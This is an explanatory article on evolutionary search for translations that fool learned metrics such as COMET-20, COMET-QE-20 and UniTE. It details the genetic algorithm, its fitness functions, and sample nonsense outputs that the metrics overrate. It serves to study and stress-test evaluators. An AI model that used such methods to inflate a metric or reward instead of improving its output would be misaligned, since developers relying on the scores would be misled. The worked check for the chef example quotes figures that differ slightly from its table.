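# Evolutionary search for translations that fool learned evaluation metrics

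## Learned translation metrics and why they can be fooled

Translation metrics are programs that score the quality of a machine translation, so that developers can compare systems without paying people to read every output. The source is the sentence to be translated, the candidate is the machine's translation, and the reference is a human translation used for comparison. Older metrics count the words or characters that the candidate and reference share. Most newer ones are neural networks trained to predict the rating a human would give, and they have unintended blind spots. Jon and Bojar (2023), in *Breeding Machine Translations*, searched for these blind spots with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure loosely modelled on natural selection that repeatedly alters translations and favours the ones that score higher. The search can produce text that the metric rates highly but a human reader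 would reject.

### Counting shared words

BLEU, which dates from 2002, measures how many of the candidate's n-grams (runs of one, two, three or four consecutive words) also occur in the reference, and it lowers the score of candidates that are too short. chrF does something similar with runs of characters, so a word with the wrong ending still earns partial credit. Both are string-based metrics, which compare spellings and don't take meaning into account.

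Suppose the reference translation is "The doctor postponed the operation". One system produces "The doctor delayed the operation", which is fine, and another produces "The doctor cancelled the operation", which could cause real trouble. Each candidate shares four of its five words and two of its four word pairs with the reference. BLEU gives them the same score because it treats both the synonym and the mistranslation as a word missing from the reference. chrF scores them within half a point of each other on its 100-point scale.

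### How COMET turns sentences into a score

*COMET* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020), a paper from the translation company Unbabel, replaced the counting with comparing vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent sentences. The method has two components.

The first is an encoder, XLM-RoBERTa, a language model already trained to fill in masked words in text from many languages. It processes the source, candidate and reference separately, producing a vector at each layer for every token (a word or a piece of one). COMET combines the layers using weights learned in training, then averages over the tokens to get one vector per sentence. Because the encoder is multilingual, the vectors for a Czech source and an English candidate are in the same space.

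The second component is the output layer. It receives a long list built from the three vectors:

[v_candidate; v_reference; v_candidate ⊙ v_source; v_candidate ⊙ v_reference; |v_candidate − v_source|; |v_candidate − v_reference|]

The sign ⊙ denotes multiplying two vectors entry by entry, and the bars denote the absolute difference in each entry. These products and differences make it easy for a small neural network to detect where the candidate differs from the other two texts. The network outputs a single number, and training adjusts both the network and the encoder to reduce the squared difference between that number and a human score. Rei and colleagues left the source vector itself out of the list because adding it had helped so little.

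The human scores come in several kinds. In direct assessment, mostly non-expert raters score a translation from 0 to 100. Under Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), professional translators mark each error, and a major error generally counts five times as much as a minor one. One of the first COMET models was trained on only 12,000 MQM-rated translations of customer-support messages. The later COMET-22 was trained mainly on direct assessments gathered between 2017 and 2019, according to *Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025).

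Deguchi, Chousa and Sakai (2025), in *Hacking Neural Evaluation Metrics with Single Hub Text*, write the whole calculation compactly as

S(candidate; source, reference) = s(v_source, v_candidate, v_reference)

where s is the output layer. The formula also makes a weakness easier to see. The output layer never receives the words of the candidate, only one vector of fixed length. Any text whose vector lands in a favourable place will score well, whether or not it is a sentence. And training corrects the network only around the vectors of translations that somebody rated. Elsewhere its output is extrapolation.

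Other learned metrics differ in which texts they take and how they encode them. A reference-free metric, or quality estimation model, takes only the source and the candidate, which is useful when no human translation exists. *Unbabel's Participation in the WMT20 Metrics Shared Task* (Rei, Stewart and colleagues, 2020) describes COMET models entered in a track for such metrics, and COMET-QE-20 belongs to that generation. Without a reference, the model must compare texts in two different languages, and Rei and colleagues had already judged that the reference carries the most important information. CometKiwi-22, the reference-free model of 2022, encodes the source and candidate together rather than separately. BLEURT jointly encodes the candidate and the reference and ignores the source. UniTE is a single model that can take the source, the reference or both alongside the candidate.

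### How researchers validate a metric

A metric earns trust by agreeing with people. Every year the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT) collects the outputs of many translation systems, has humans rate them, and measures how well each metric reproduces the ratings. The COMET paper used a correlation in the style of Kendall's tau. For every pair of candidates for the same source, one of which humans preferred, the pair is concordant if the metric also scores that one higher and discordant otherwise:

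τ = (concordant − discordant) / (concordant + discordant)

On English-to-German outputs from 2019, BLEU scored 0.248, chrF 0.321 and the COMET model trained on the 12,000 support messages 0.398. These scores mean that BLEU agreed with the human judgments on about 62% of the pairs and COMET on about 70%, a clear improvement that still left about three pairs in ten wrong.

Newer campaigns test whether a metric ranks whole systems as humans do and whether it correctly orders individual translations of the same passage. *Scaling up COMETKIWI* (2023) reported that its models beat GPT-4 by a large margin at scoring sentences. Since then, general-purpose language models prompted for a rating have overtaken the specialised networks in the overall rankings on these tests, but the main learned families are still in use. Google's MetricX-25, described in *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* (Juraska, Domhan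 and colleagues, 2025), adds a scoring layer to the language model Gemma 3 and works with or without a reference. xCOMET, a larger relative of COMET, marks errors as well as giving a score.

The table shows average agreement with humans at WMT25 and WMT26. The WMT25 figures come from Lavie and colleagues, and the WMT26 figures are as reproduced in *Hy-MT3* (Tencent Hunyuan Team, 2026). The formulas and languages differed between the two years, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

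| Metric | Kind | WMT25 | WMT26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TASER-Ref (OpenAI o3) | language model as judge | 0.698 | – |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | language model as judge | – | 0.830 |
| chrF | string-based | 0.672 | 0.746 |
| COMET-22 | learned, with reference | 0.624 | 0.736 |
| MetricX-25 | learned, reference optional | 0.621 | – |
| xCOMET-XXL | learned, with reference | – | 0.681 |
| CometKiwi-22 | learned, reference-free | 0.505 | 0.575 |

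The judges are also good at finding individual errors. In *Beyond Prompts*, Popov, Bokhyan and colleagues (2026) had professional linguists mark errors in English-to-Russian translations. A combination of several language models matched the linguists' markings slightly better than the linguists matched one another, at about a twentieth of the cost, while xCOMET-XXL found far fewer of the errors. Jon and Bojar attacked COMET-20 and COMET-QE-20, which are now old models, so a weakness in them may not carry over to a prompted language model.

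### Why good correlation does not protect a metric

Surprisingly, chrF ranks above COMET-22 in both columns. Lavie and colleagues suggest several reasons for the 2025 result, including harder and longer source texts and a wider range of languages, but they do not claim to have settled the matter. Some of the competing translation systems had used automatic metrics in their own training, which skewed their outputs towards high scores. Lavie and colleagues tested whether this was a cause by keeping only systems unlikely to have done it. COMET-22's agreement with human rankings of the systems rose from 0.709 to 0.770, and MetricX-25's from 0.711 to 0.756, while chrF's barely changed. Part of the learned metrics' poor performance therefore came from the translations they were scoring.

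A metric's correlation is always measured on a particular collection of texts. In these campaigns, the texts come from working translation systems, about twenty per language pair in 2025. Because these systems are all built to translate the source, most of their outputs are at least on the right subject. On such texts, a metric can achieve a respectable correlation by detecting features that merely accompany quality, such as fluent phrasing.

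The WMT25 organisers included Sentinel-cand as a control. This learned model receives only the candidate translation, without the source or a reference, so it cannot check whether the translation is correct. It ranked low, as the organisers had hoped, but its average agreement with humans was 0.533, higher than CometKiwi-22's 0.505. A correlation of this size is therefore no evidence that a metric checks meaning, though the result does not show that CometKiwi-22 ignores the source.

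Learned metrics can misjudge unusual outputs. At WMT25, some systems asked for Serbian in Cyrillic produced Latin script, and human raters gave many of these translations scores near zero. Lavie and colleagues tested how well each metric identified the catastrophic Serbian outputs, using a score that combines the share of them it caught with the share of its flagged outputs that were in fact catastrophic. A second human rater scored 86%, while COMET-22 scored 42% even with the most favourable threshold for flagging. Deguchi and colleagues constructed a single string of jumbled scripts and symbols and used it as the Japanese translation of every sentence in a test set. COMET-22 gave it a higher average score than the real translations from a small translation model.

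### When the score becomes the goal

Text like that string matters mainly because developers use metrics to decide what gets produced, as well as to grade the outputs of ordinary systems. Many systems generate several candidates and keep the one a metric prefers, either by scoring each against the source or by minimum Bayes risk decoding, which uses the other candidates as stand-in references. The organisers' *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) warns that automatic rankings may favour systems built this way. Developers also use metrics to filter training data. Garland and Berger (2026), in *Pterodactyl*, designed a cheap language-model judge for this purpose, and Deguchi and colleagues point out that some corpus filtering relies on COMET alone. A metric can also serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, where the translation model changes its behaviour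 to raise the score.

All of these uses are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. High-scoring translations include both good ones and ones whose scores are too high. Selecting for the score favours both, and stronger selection can increase the share of overrated translations.

Jon and Bojar saw a mild version of this problem before they ran any genetic algorithm. They had a model produce 40 English candidates for each of 150 Czech sentences, then compared the model's first choice with the candidate that COMET-QE-20 scored highest. The COMET-QE-20 score rose from 0.244 to 0.384. BLEURT and UniTE also rose a little, so some of the gain may well have been real, but BLEU and chrF both fell. A search that writes its own candidates can find more nonsensical translations, because it isn't limited to 40 candidates from a competent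 model.

A metric can overrate a bad translation by giving it a high score, or overpenalise a harmless change by lowering the score far too much. Earlier studies reviewed by Jon and Bojar found that learned metrics were weak at detecting wrong names and numbers, and critical changes of meaning such as a dropped negation, all of which alter very little of the text. These are cases of overrating. In a pair printed by Juraska and colleagues, the reference has "draught" and the candidate has "draft", the American spelling of the same word. A metric that treated this difference as a serious mistake would be overpenalising. In data filtering, overrating lets bad translations through and overpenalising throws good ones away. Most searches for adversarial translations target overrating, since that is what an optimiser will exploit.

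Jon and Bojar used a genetic algorithm, a method that dates from the 1950s. It starts with a population of possible solutions, here candidate translations, and a fitness function that scores them, here using one or more metrics. Candidates with higher scores are more likely to become parents. The algorithm combines parts of two parents (crossover), makes random changes to the results (mutation), and uses them as the next generation, repeating the process for a fixed number of rounds. Earlier studies had mostly started from a kind of error, such as a changed number, and tested whether metrics detected it. A genetic algorithm needs only the metric's score, with no access to its internals and no theory of its weaknesses, so it can find errors that nobody thought to test for.

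## How the genetic algorithm builds new translations

The algorithm works on one source sentence at a time. It starts with 40 candidates from an ordinary translation model and returns the candidate with the highest fitness, which is its score on one or more metrics. Jon and Bojar ran the loop below for 300 generations per sentence. A gene is one position in a candidate and holds either a token or nothing. The number of genes is l.

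```
population = 50 copies of each of the 40 initial candidates
repeat 300 times:
    score every candidate with the fitness function

    for each candidate in the population:              # selection
        pick two other candidates at random
        the best-scoring of the three becomes a parent

    for each successive pair of parents:               # crossover
        with probability 0.1:
            choose a random position
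            swap everything after it between the two
        the resulting pair become children

    for each gene of each child:                       # mutation
        if it holds a token:
            with probability 1/l, put in another token
            with probability 1/(10 l), empty it
        if it is empty:
            with probability 1/(10 l), put in a token

    population = the children
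return the best-scoring candidate
```

### Encoding a sentence as genes

The genetic algorithm swaps parts of sentences position by position, but sentences differ in length. Jon and Bojar therefore store every candidate as a list of the same length, called its chromosome, and fill the unused positions with empty genes.

One of the paper's examples is the sentence "Genetic algorithm can be used to produce novel solutions." It has ten tokens, nine words and a full stop. An empty gene follows each token, making 20 genes. The algorithm then adds empty genes to the end of every candidate until each is 1.1 times the length of the longest original candidate. If this sentence is the longest in its population, every chromosome has 22 genes. The paper's other example, "Genetic algorithm creates new solutions.", has six tokens, so 16 of its 22 genes are empty. The metric never receives the empty genes,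 so they don't affect the score.

With this layout, every edit is a replacement. Replacing one token with another is a substitution, filling an empty gene is an insertion, and emptying a filled gene is a deletion. The list never changes length, so any two candidates can still be crossed over.

The layout also limits where the sentence can grow. Only one empty gene lies between neighbouring words, so the search can insert just one word there unless it deletes something first. The end of the sentence has more room, with three empty genes after the full stop in the longer example and eleven in the shorter one. Several of the published adversarial translations have stray words after the full stop, and the encoding may be part of the reason. *GAATME* (Jon and Bojar, 2024), a follow-up that uses the algorithm to build test sets for metrics, also places empty genes before the tokens, so the search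 can add a word at the start.

### The starting population

Half of the initial candidates come from beam search, which builds a translation word by word while keeping the 20 most probable partial versions. The other half come from sampling, in which the model draws each word at random according to its probabilities. Sampling produces more varied translations, but more of them are bad.

Beam-search candidates and samples together make a better starting point than either alone. Jon and Bojar used the human reference to find the candidate with the highest COMET-20 score for each sentence. These scores averaged 0.690 when they chose from the 20 beam-search candidates, 0.663 from the 20 samples and 0.715 from all 40.

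The algorithm copies each candidate 50 times to reach a population of 2,000. The copies of a candidate start out identical, but they allow many different edits of the same translation to compete in a single generation.

### Choosing the parents

Each candidate enters a tournament with two others picked at random, and the best-scoring of the three becomes a parent. In Jon and Bojar's example, four candidates score 0.7, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.8. Those scoring 0.7 and 0.8 win two tournaments each, so the other two do not become parents.

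A tournament depends only on the order of the scores, which suits learned metrics. An older method, proportionate selection, gives each candidate offspring in proportion to its score. It can't use COMET-20's negative scores without rescaling them, and it gives better candidates little advantage when scores are close together. A candidate scoring 0.62 in a population that averages 0.60 would increase its share by only about 3% in a generation. Goldberg and Deb showed in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms* (1991) that tournaments maintain strong growth of the best solutions, while unscaled proportionate selection is worse at maintaining steady selection pressure.

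The growth is fast. Let p be the best candidate's share of the population. A tournament fails to select it only when all three contestants are something else, which happens with probability (1 − p)³. Ignoring crossover and mutation, its expected share in the next generation is

p' = 1 − (1 − p)³

One candidate out of 40 starts with a 2.5% share of the population. Its share rises to 7%, 20%, 50% and 87% over the next four generations, because the share of everything else is cubed each time. By the sixth generation, it will almost certainly have replaced everything else. Goldberg and Deb derived the corresponding rule for tournaments between two candidates, in which the share of everything else is squared.

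A copy of the worst candidate wins a tournament only when both opponents are also copies of that candidate. Together, the 50 copies have about a 3% chance of producing even one parent, so the algorithm usually discards this candidate before mutation alters it. Better candidates also disappear quickly. If all 2,000 scores were different, about 48% of the population would win no tournament in a given round. Numerical results in *Calculating the Expected Loss of Diversity of Selection Schemes* also show that tournaments lose many more individuals than an earlier standard estimate implied.

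Chance also removes some variety. *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms* (Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini, 2025) studies genetic drift, the change that random selection causes in a population even among equally fit members. Drift is faster in small populations. In this search, it acts on candidates with the same words but different gaps, because the metric gives them identical scores.

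The 40 initial candidates therefore supply variety for only a few generations. This can lead to premature convergence, in which the population settles on a decent solution before the search has explored better ones. A candidate that starts in tenth place might have become the best after two good edits, but it is unlikely to survive long enough to get them.

### Crossover

The algorithm goes through the 2,000 parents in pairs. It crosses about 100 of the 1,000 pairs, cutting both chromosomes at the same random position and exchanging their tails, and leaves the rest alone. Cutting the two example sentences after gene 10 gives:

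| | Before the cut | After the cut |
|---|---|---|
| First parent | Genetic algorithm can be used | to produce novel solutions. |
| Second parent | Genetic algorithm creates new solutions | . |
| First child | Genetic algorithm can be used | . |
| Second child | Genetic algorithm creates new solutions | to produce novel solutions. |

Both children read smoothly, although the first has lost half its content and the second repeats itself. Most other cuts do more damage. A cut after gene 6 produces "Genetic algorithm can new solutions." and "Genetic algorithm creates be used to produce novel solutions." A cut after gene 18 leaves one child with no full stop and the other with two. Crossover matches genes by position, ignoring grammar and meaning, so it works badly when two candidates phrase the sentence differently.

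Because one initial candidate rapidly takes over the population, after a few generations most pairs of parents descend from it and have the same words in the same genes, so exchanging tails seldom breaks the sentence. Crossover can then combine improvements that arose separately. If one parent has a score-raising word in gene 3 and the other has one in gene 17, a cut anywhere between those genes gives one child both words. But by then crossover can hardly ever combine the phrasing of two different initial translations, because nearly all of the population comes from one of them.

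### Mutation

Mutation then goes through every gene of every child. In a chromosome of 22 genes, each token has a 1/22 chance of substitution and a 1/220 chance of deletion, and each empty gene has a 1/220 chance of receiving a token. The longer example has ten tokens and twelve empty genes, so the expected number of mutations is

10 × 1/22 + 10 × 1/220 + 12 × 1/220 ≈ 0.55

The chance that a child escapes mutation altogether is

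(1 − 1/22 − 1/220)¹⁰ × (1 − 1/220)¹² ≈ 0.57

About 57% of the children therefore receive no edits, and most of the others receive one. The edit rates fall as the chromosome gets longer, so these figures are nearly the same for the longest candidate in any population, whatever its length. Making few edits is sensible when most random edits do harm, because if a child received five at once, one good replacement would usually be discarded along with four bad ones.

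Mutation also slows the takeover. If only 57% of the best candidate's copies stay intact, their number at first grows by a factor of about 1.7 per generation instead of 3. The intact copies level off at just under half the population after about ten generations, and most of the rest are altered versions of the same candidate. The search then consists of testing small changes to one sentence, about 1,100 per generation.

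Occasionally, one of these changes produces a new best candidate, which then has to spread through the population from a single copy. Goldberg and Deb's formula for takeover time, adapted to tournaments of three, gives about nine generations for a population of 2,000. Mutation lengthens this to around 16. A run of 300 generations therefore has time for fewer than 20 complete replacements one after another, though several improvements can spread at once and crossover can combine them.

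A new best candidate can also be lost. It always wins its own tournament and wins two others on average, but the published procedure doesn't carry the best candidate forward unchanged. In the ten-token example, it has roughly a one-in-seven chance of losing every intact copy in its first generation. This risk doesn't apply to an established best candidate with hundreds of copies. Jon (2024), in *Are We Losing Textual Diversity to Natural Language Processing?*, accordingly describes the final translation as scoring at least as well as the best initial candidate on the search's objective.

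### Where the new words come from

The algorithm substitutes and inserts tokens from a pool, so the choice of pool determines which translations it can reach. Jon and Bojar first tried three sources. The first was the tokens in the 40 initial candidates. The second was a commercial Czech–English dictionary, in which the program looked up each source word's base form and collected the English translations in all their inflected forms. The third was a general English wordlist unrelated to the sentence. For the 2024 test sets, they combined a full wordlist with the words of the reference.

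The table shows how much the search raised three metrics in the first set of experiments. For each column, the search used the metric named at the top as the fitness, calculated against the human reference. The scores are averages over 150 sentences.

| Source of new tokens | chrF | BLEU | COMET-20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search: the model's first choice | 56.6 | 30.1 | 0.500 |
| No search: best of the 40 candidates | 65.4 | 43.2 | 0.715 |
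| Search with no new tokens | 71.4 | 50.8 | 0.772 |
| Initial candidates | 84.9 | 68.9 | 0.887 |
| Initial candidates and dictionary | 87.1 | 69.5 | 0.897 |
| English wordlist | 83.2 | 54.0 | 0.837 |

Recombining the candidates without new tokens works better than choosing the best of them, so crossover helps even though the initial variety soon disappears. Allowing mutation to insert words from the other candidates adds a further gain, about twice as large for COMET-20 and larger still for the string-based metrics. It also offsets some of the early loss of diversity, because mutation can reintroduce a word after every candidate containing it has been eliminated. The dictionary adds little, probably because the 40 candidates already contain most of the useful words.

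The wordlist gives lower scores than the initial candidates do, even though it includes far more words. The mutation rates suggest why. Suppose that replacing one particular word in the 22-gene example with another particular word would raise the score. With a pool of 30 words, this edit will occur about three times per generation among the 2,000 children. With a pool of 100,000 words, it has only about a 24% chance of occurring at least once in 300 generations. BLEU drops most, presumably because it rewards only exact matches with the reference, whereas many different words can raise a COMET score. Adding the reference's words to the pool makes exact matches available to the search. The comparison is rough because the wordlist figures come from one run each, while most of the others are averages of several.

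Jon and Bojar used the wordlist to look for weaknesses in the metrics, where a wide choice of errors matters more than a high score. A pool taken from the initial candidates contains only words plausible enough for a competent model to produce for this sentence, so it can't supply an irrelevant place name or an obscure adjective that a metric might score highly. When COMET-20 was the fitness function, switching from the initial candidates and dictionary to the wordlist reduced the average UniTE score from 0.588 to 0.474. UniTE had no influence on the search, so the drop suggests that the wider pool gave worse translations, though 0.474 is still above the 0.300 of the model's first choice.

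### The computing cost

Scoring takes up most of the time. A population of 2,000 over 300 generations requires scoring up to 600,000 candidates per sentence, 15,000 times as many as the original 40. Caching the scores of repeated candidates can save some of this work. With the slowest fitness function, a combination of COMET-20 and COMET-QE-20, Jon and Bojar needed five days on one RTX A4000 graphics card to process 150 sentences, or 48 minutes per sentence.

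The 2024 version stops after 150 generations, which halves the maximum number of scorings to 300,000, but most of its runs evaluate several metrics for each candidate. Because BLEURT needs about five times as much computation as COMET, Jon and Bojar never included it as an extra metric when they searched for other metrics' weaknesses, though they did search for BLEURT's own.

Because the algorithm requires so much computation, Jon and Bojar tested only the first 150 sentences of a standard test set, ran some configurations once and never tuned the algorithm's parameters. They later called their settings arbitrary, based on some previous experience. In *CUNI at WMT23 General Translation Task*, Jon, Popel and Bojar (2023) used the same algorithm to improve translations for a competition. They kept the tournament size and the crossover and mutation rates, with populations of 1,400 and 1,750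 and runs of 130 and 250 generations, and again did not search for better values because of the computation required. The figures for how quickly the population converges therefore describe one untuned configuration, and a different one might find more adversarial translations or find them sooner.

### The objection to brute force

Jon and Bojar acknowledge that the method takes a lot of computation and is too exploratory, and that a more principled search for weaknesses might be possible. A researcher who suspects that a metric ignores numbers can get a clear answer in minutes by changing the numbers in a few hundred translations and looking at the scores.

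The competition results partly support the criticism that the search is wasteful. Only 21.7% of the final translations were new in the English-to-Czech entry, and 35.1% in the Czech-to-Ukrainian entry. For all the other sentences, the long search returned a candidate that was already in the initial list. The fitness function used there combined several metrics, had no access to a reference, and was meant to favour good translations. When Jon and Bojar optimised a single metric against the reference with the wordlist, 87% to 93% of the results were new, so the search is easier to justify when the aim is to find flaws in a metric.

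They reply that hand-designed tests find only the errors somebody anticipated. They compare this to deep learning, where general architectures trained on more data have displaced models with more built-in human assumptions, and they cite Richard Sutton's essay *The Bitter Lesson*, which defends this view. They add that metrics themselves come mostly from trial and error rather than solid theory, so a similarly empirical, almost brute-force search may be an effective way to probe them.

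The first part of the reply is convincing, and the later experiments include an example. Jon and Bojar had not known that the wordlist contained foreign and unfamiliar words, and nobody had planned a test for them. They found out because the search against BLEURT kept putting these words into translations.

The comparison with deep learning is weaker. It supports searching without a list of expected errors, but a general search can still be more or less efficient, and a search that takes 48 minutes per sentence is poor support for an argument about scale. The search also depends on assumptions. The pool fixes the available words, and the algorithm must usually reach a translation through small edits, each good enough to survive selection. For example, swapping the names of a murderer and a victim takes two substitutions. If the intermediate version, with the same name twice, scores badly,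 the algorithm may never produce the swap, even if the metric would have rated it highly. With a large wordlist, a run also tries only a fraction of the possible single-word changes. Finding a weakness is therefore informative, but failing to find one is weak evidence that the metric lacks it.

Several untested settings could make the search less wasteful. Jon and Bojar suggest tuning the mutation and crossover rates with a grid search, which systematically tries combinations of values, and they mention other selection methods. Gentler selection would keep the initial candidates in the population longer but would slow progress. Jon and colleagues propose starting from a larger and more diverse set of candidates, which would also enlarge the pool of relevant words.

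Another suggestion is to choose replacement words by nearest-neighbour search, for example among words with similar vectors. This would waste fewer mutations on hopeless edits, but it would also bring back some of the assumptions the method was meant to avoid, since it favours errors that replace a word with a similar one.

The last proposal is to use a multi-objective algorithm such as NSGA-II when the fitness function includes several metrics. The current algorithm adds the scores together, so a large gain on one metric can hide a loss on another. NSGA-II instead favours a candidate if no other candidate scores at least as well on every metric and better on at least one. It could keep candidates with different trade-offs between the metrics in a single population, whereas the current method needs a separate run for each weighting.

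## Scoring candidates and deciding which are adversarial

Over 300 generations, the genetic algorithm will raise almost any score, whether or not the translations improve. The meaning of its results therefore depends on how Jon and Bojar calculated fitness and how they decided that a high-scoring translation was bad.

### Fitness with and without a human reference

When searching for weaknesses in metrics, Jon and Bojar calculated fitness against the human reference, as in an ordinary evaluation. Using the reference is fair here because the aim is to expose the metric's flaws, not to translate a new sentence.

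A working translation system has no reference. For that case they used minimum Bayes risk (MBR) decoding, which chooses the translation

h* = argmax_{h ∈ H(x)} E_{y ∼ p(y|x)} [U(y, h)]

Here x is the source, H(x) is the set of possible translations, p(y|x) is the probability that y is a correct translation, and U(y, h) is the metric's score for h when y serves as the reference. In other words, MBR picks the translation with the highest expected score, given that nobody knows the right reference. The full expectation is impossible to compute, so the genetic algorithm averages over the 40 initial candidates:

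fitness(h) = (1/40) · [U(y₁, h) + … + U(y₄₀, h)]

The 40 stand-in references stay the same throughout the search, even when the population consists entirely of edited sentences. If they evolved too, the population could drift anywhere and still score well as long as its members stayed similar to each other. For COMET, U also takes the source as input. A reference-free metric doesn't use y, so its fitness is the same with or without a human reference.

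With a metric that only counts matches, MBR gives the search little reason to change anything. Suppose a translation model offers three candidates, and a simplified metric counts the words that match the reference position by position:

- The chef killed the model
- A chef killed the model
- The chef murdered the model

The first candidate matches itself in five positions and each of the others in four, for an average of 4.33. The other two average 4. The first already has the most common word in every position, so any substitution lowers its score. Changing "killed" to "stabbed", for example, reduces the average to 3.67. If the metric instead uses a human reference, "The cook killed the model", replacing "chef" with "cook" raises the score from 4 to 5, even though none of the candidates contains "cook".

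Jon and colleagues call this consensus decoding, because the winner is the candidate closest to all the others. As the example predicts, only 4% to 9% of the final translations were new when the search used BLEU under MBR, compared with 76% to 93% when it used BLEU with the human reference. chrF matches the prediction less closely, with 26% to 73% of its MBR results being new. This is probably because Jon and Bojar used a version of chrF that gives more weight to covering the reference than to avoiding extra text, so a candidate can raise its score by collecting fragments from several stand-in references. BLEU counts exact runs of words, which inserted fragments tend to break.

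MBR also makes it harder to identify the cause of a bad result. *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding* (Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag, 2024) suggests that a metric that ignores the source can favour fluent but invented content because it occurs in many of the stand-in references. The metric is then correctly measuring similarity to bad references, whereas a high score for nonsense against a good human reference is the metric's own error.

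### Checking the result with a held-out metric

A high fitness score can't show that a translation is bad, so the 2023 experiments also used a held-out metric, which had no influence on the search. Jon and Bojar chose UniTE because it agreed well with human ratings, it was the newest of their metrics, and its developers had addressed some known flaws of the older ones. UniTE and COMET also came from different teams, which slightly reduced the risk that they would make the same mistakes.

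Let O be the score from the target metric and H the score from the held-out metric. The label "init" marks the initial candidate that the target metric likes best, and "ga" marks the result of the genetic algorithm. A sentence counts as adversarial if

O_init + m_o < O_ga and H_init > H_ga + m_h

The target score must rise by more than the margin m_o, and the held-out score must fall by more than the margin m_h. Jon and Bojar set both margins to 0.001.

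One of the Czech sources says that a chef killed a model. The initial translation lacks articles but is otherwise correct. With COMET-QE-20 as the target metric, the search produced this:

| Translation | COMET-QE-20 | UniTE |
|---|---|---|
| Model was killed by chef. | 0.2804 | 0.6965 |
| Model Kiranti Tarkio killed by molluscan stalkier | 0.6389 | −1.2247 |

The first condition holds because 0.2814 is less than 0.6389, and the second holds because 0.6965 is greater than −1.2237. The COMET-QE-20 score rose by 0.36 while the UniTE score fell by 1.92, and any reader of English would see that the translation got worse.

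### Small drops and lucky scores

Most cases are less clear, and Jon later called the comparison only a rudimentary indicator of a metric's robustness. One problem is that the margin can be small. Jon and Bojar print two initial translations of another Czech sentence, "He does not encounter negative or dismissive attitudes" and "She doesn't encounter a negative or dismissive attitude". The two differ in meaning only in the person's sex, which the Czech verb doesn't specify. UniTE gives the first −0.538 and the second 0.294. With a gap of 0.83 between two such similar translations, a drop of 0.001 means very little.

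A larger margin would remove trivial drops, but it would also remove real errors. In one result of the search against COMET-20, a man held by police "without accusation of committing a crime" became a man held "without accubation of a crime" (accubation means reclining at a meal). UniTE's score fell by only 0.07, less than a tenth of the gap between the two harmless translations. No single threshold can keep this error and ignore differences like the one between "he" and "she".

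The test also measures deterioration, but it should measure whether the final translation deserves its score. The Czech idiom "jako by se nechumelilo" means roughly "as if nothing were happening". The translation model produced "It was as if he wasn't snubbing", which is already wrong, and the search turned this into "As if it didn't affaite mommet". COMET-20 plainly overrated the new version, raising the score from −0.24 to 0.69. The test detected this because UniTE scored the second version even lower than the first. If UniTE had given both the same low score, the test would have missed it.

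The highest of many noisy scores is usually too high, even if the metric has no systematic flaw and its errors scatter evenly around the true quality. This is because the top-scoring candidate is likely to be one whose error happened to be favourable. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.05, the best-scoring of 40 equally good candidates will be overrated by about 0.11 on average, and the best-scoring of 1,000 by about 0.16. A long search will therefore find overrated translations even with such a metric.

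Suppose the held-out metric makes its own, unrelated errors. If the search's gains come only from luck, the result's held-out score is about as likely to be below the starting score as above it. About half of the sentences would then pass the test, apart from those that fall within the tiny margin.

The COMET-20 results are close to this. The search raised the COMET-20 score by more than the margin on 128 of the 150 sentences, and the UniTE score fell on 57 of those, or 45%. The average UniTE score hardly changed, from 0.477 for the initial candidates that COMET-20 scored highest to 0.474 after the search. Some of the 57 contain obvious errors, as the accubation sentence does, but luck alone could produce a similar count. Luck could not explain the results for COMET-QE-20, where the average UniTE score fell from 0.327 to −0.326.

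### Penalising candidates that other metrics like

In the 2023 experiments, the search tried only to raise the target score, and any bad translations were a by-product. For their 2024 test sets, Jon and Bojar made the search look for disagreement between metrics. They added control metrics to the fitness with a negative weight:

fitness = target score − w × (sum of control scores)

The experiments used w = 0, 0.001, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.1, with all scores calculated against the human reference. A candidate gains fitness when the target metric gives it a high score and also when the control metrics give it low scores.

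The invented numbers below show the effect. A is a good translation. B contains a serious error that barely lowers its score on the target metric but sharply lowers its scores on the controls. C is a string of unrelated words. The highest fitness in each column is in bold.

| Candidate | Target score | Sum of controls | w = 0 | w = 0.01 | w = 0.05 | w = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.85 | 2.6 | **0.850** | 0.824 | 0.720 | 0.590 |
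| B | 0.83 | 0.4 | 0.830 | **0.826** | **0.810** | 0.790 |
| C | 0.70 | −1.5 | 0.700 | 0.715 | 0.775 | **0.850** |

Without controls, A ranks first. B's target score is 0.02 lower than A's and its control sum is 2.2 lower, so B overtakes A once w exceeds 0.02/2.2, or about 0.009. C overtakes B once w exceeds about 0.068. If the initial translation had a target score of 0.80, B would expose a weakness in the target metric, because the metric scores it above the initial translation despite the error. C would not, because the target metric also scores it below the initial translation. The search chooses C only because its control scores are so low.

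This happened in practice. With COMET-22 as the target and w = 0.1, the results averaged 0.788 on COMET-22, slightly below the 0.794 of the translation model's own output. Jon and Bojar checked 50 of these results by hand. All 50 contained serious new errors, but only 19 scored higher on COMET-22 than the starting translation. The fitness function has no rule against falling below the starting score. Such a rule would be simple to add and would stop the search from pursuing translations that don't fool the metric.

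The control metrics were BLEU, chrF, COMET-22, CometKiwi-22 and UniTE, excluding whichever was the target. BLEURT was too slow to use as a control. Jon and Bojar left out COMET-20 because they had found that it agreed poorly with human judgment under these conditions. A control that wrongly gives good translations low scores would steer the search towards those translations, which reveal nothing about the target.

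The formula adds the control scores without putting them on a common scale. Inside the algorithm, BLEU and chrF range from 0 to 1, and COMET-22 and CometKiwi-22 mostly stay within that range, but UniTE can fall well below −1. When COMET-22 was the target, raising w from 0 to 0.1 lowered the average control sum from 2.23 to −0.37. UniTE accounted for 58% of that drop, more than the other three control metrics combined.

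For the same reason, the effect of a given w depends on the target. When UniTE is the target, it can't also be a control, so the control sum loses the term with the widest range. Changes in UniTE's score also count for more, because the target has a weight of 1. A w of 0.1 that drives the search against COMET-22 into gibberish therefore has a much weaker effect when the target is UniTE.

### Blind spots that metrics share

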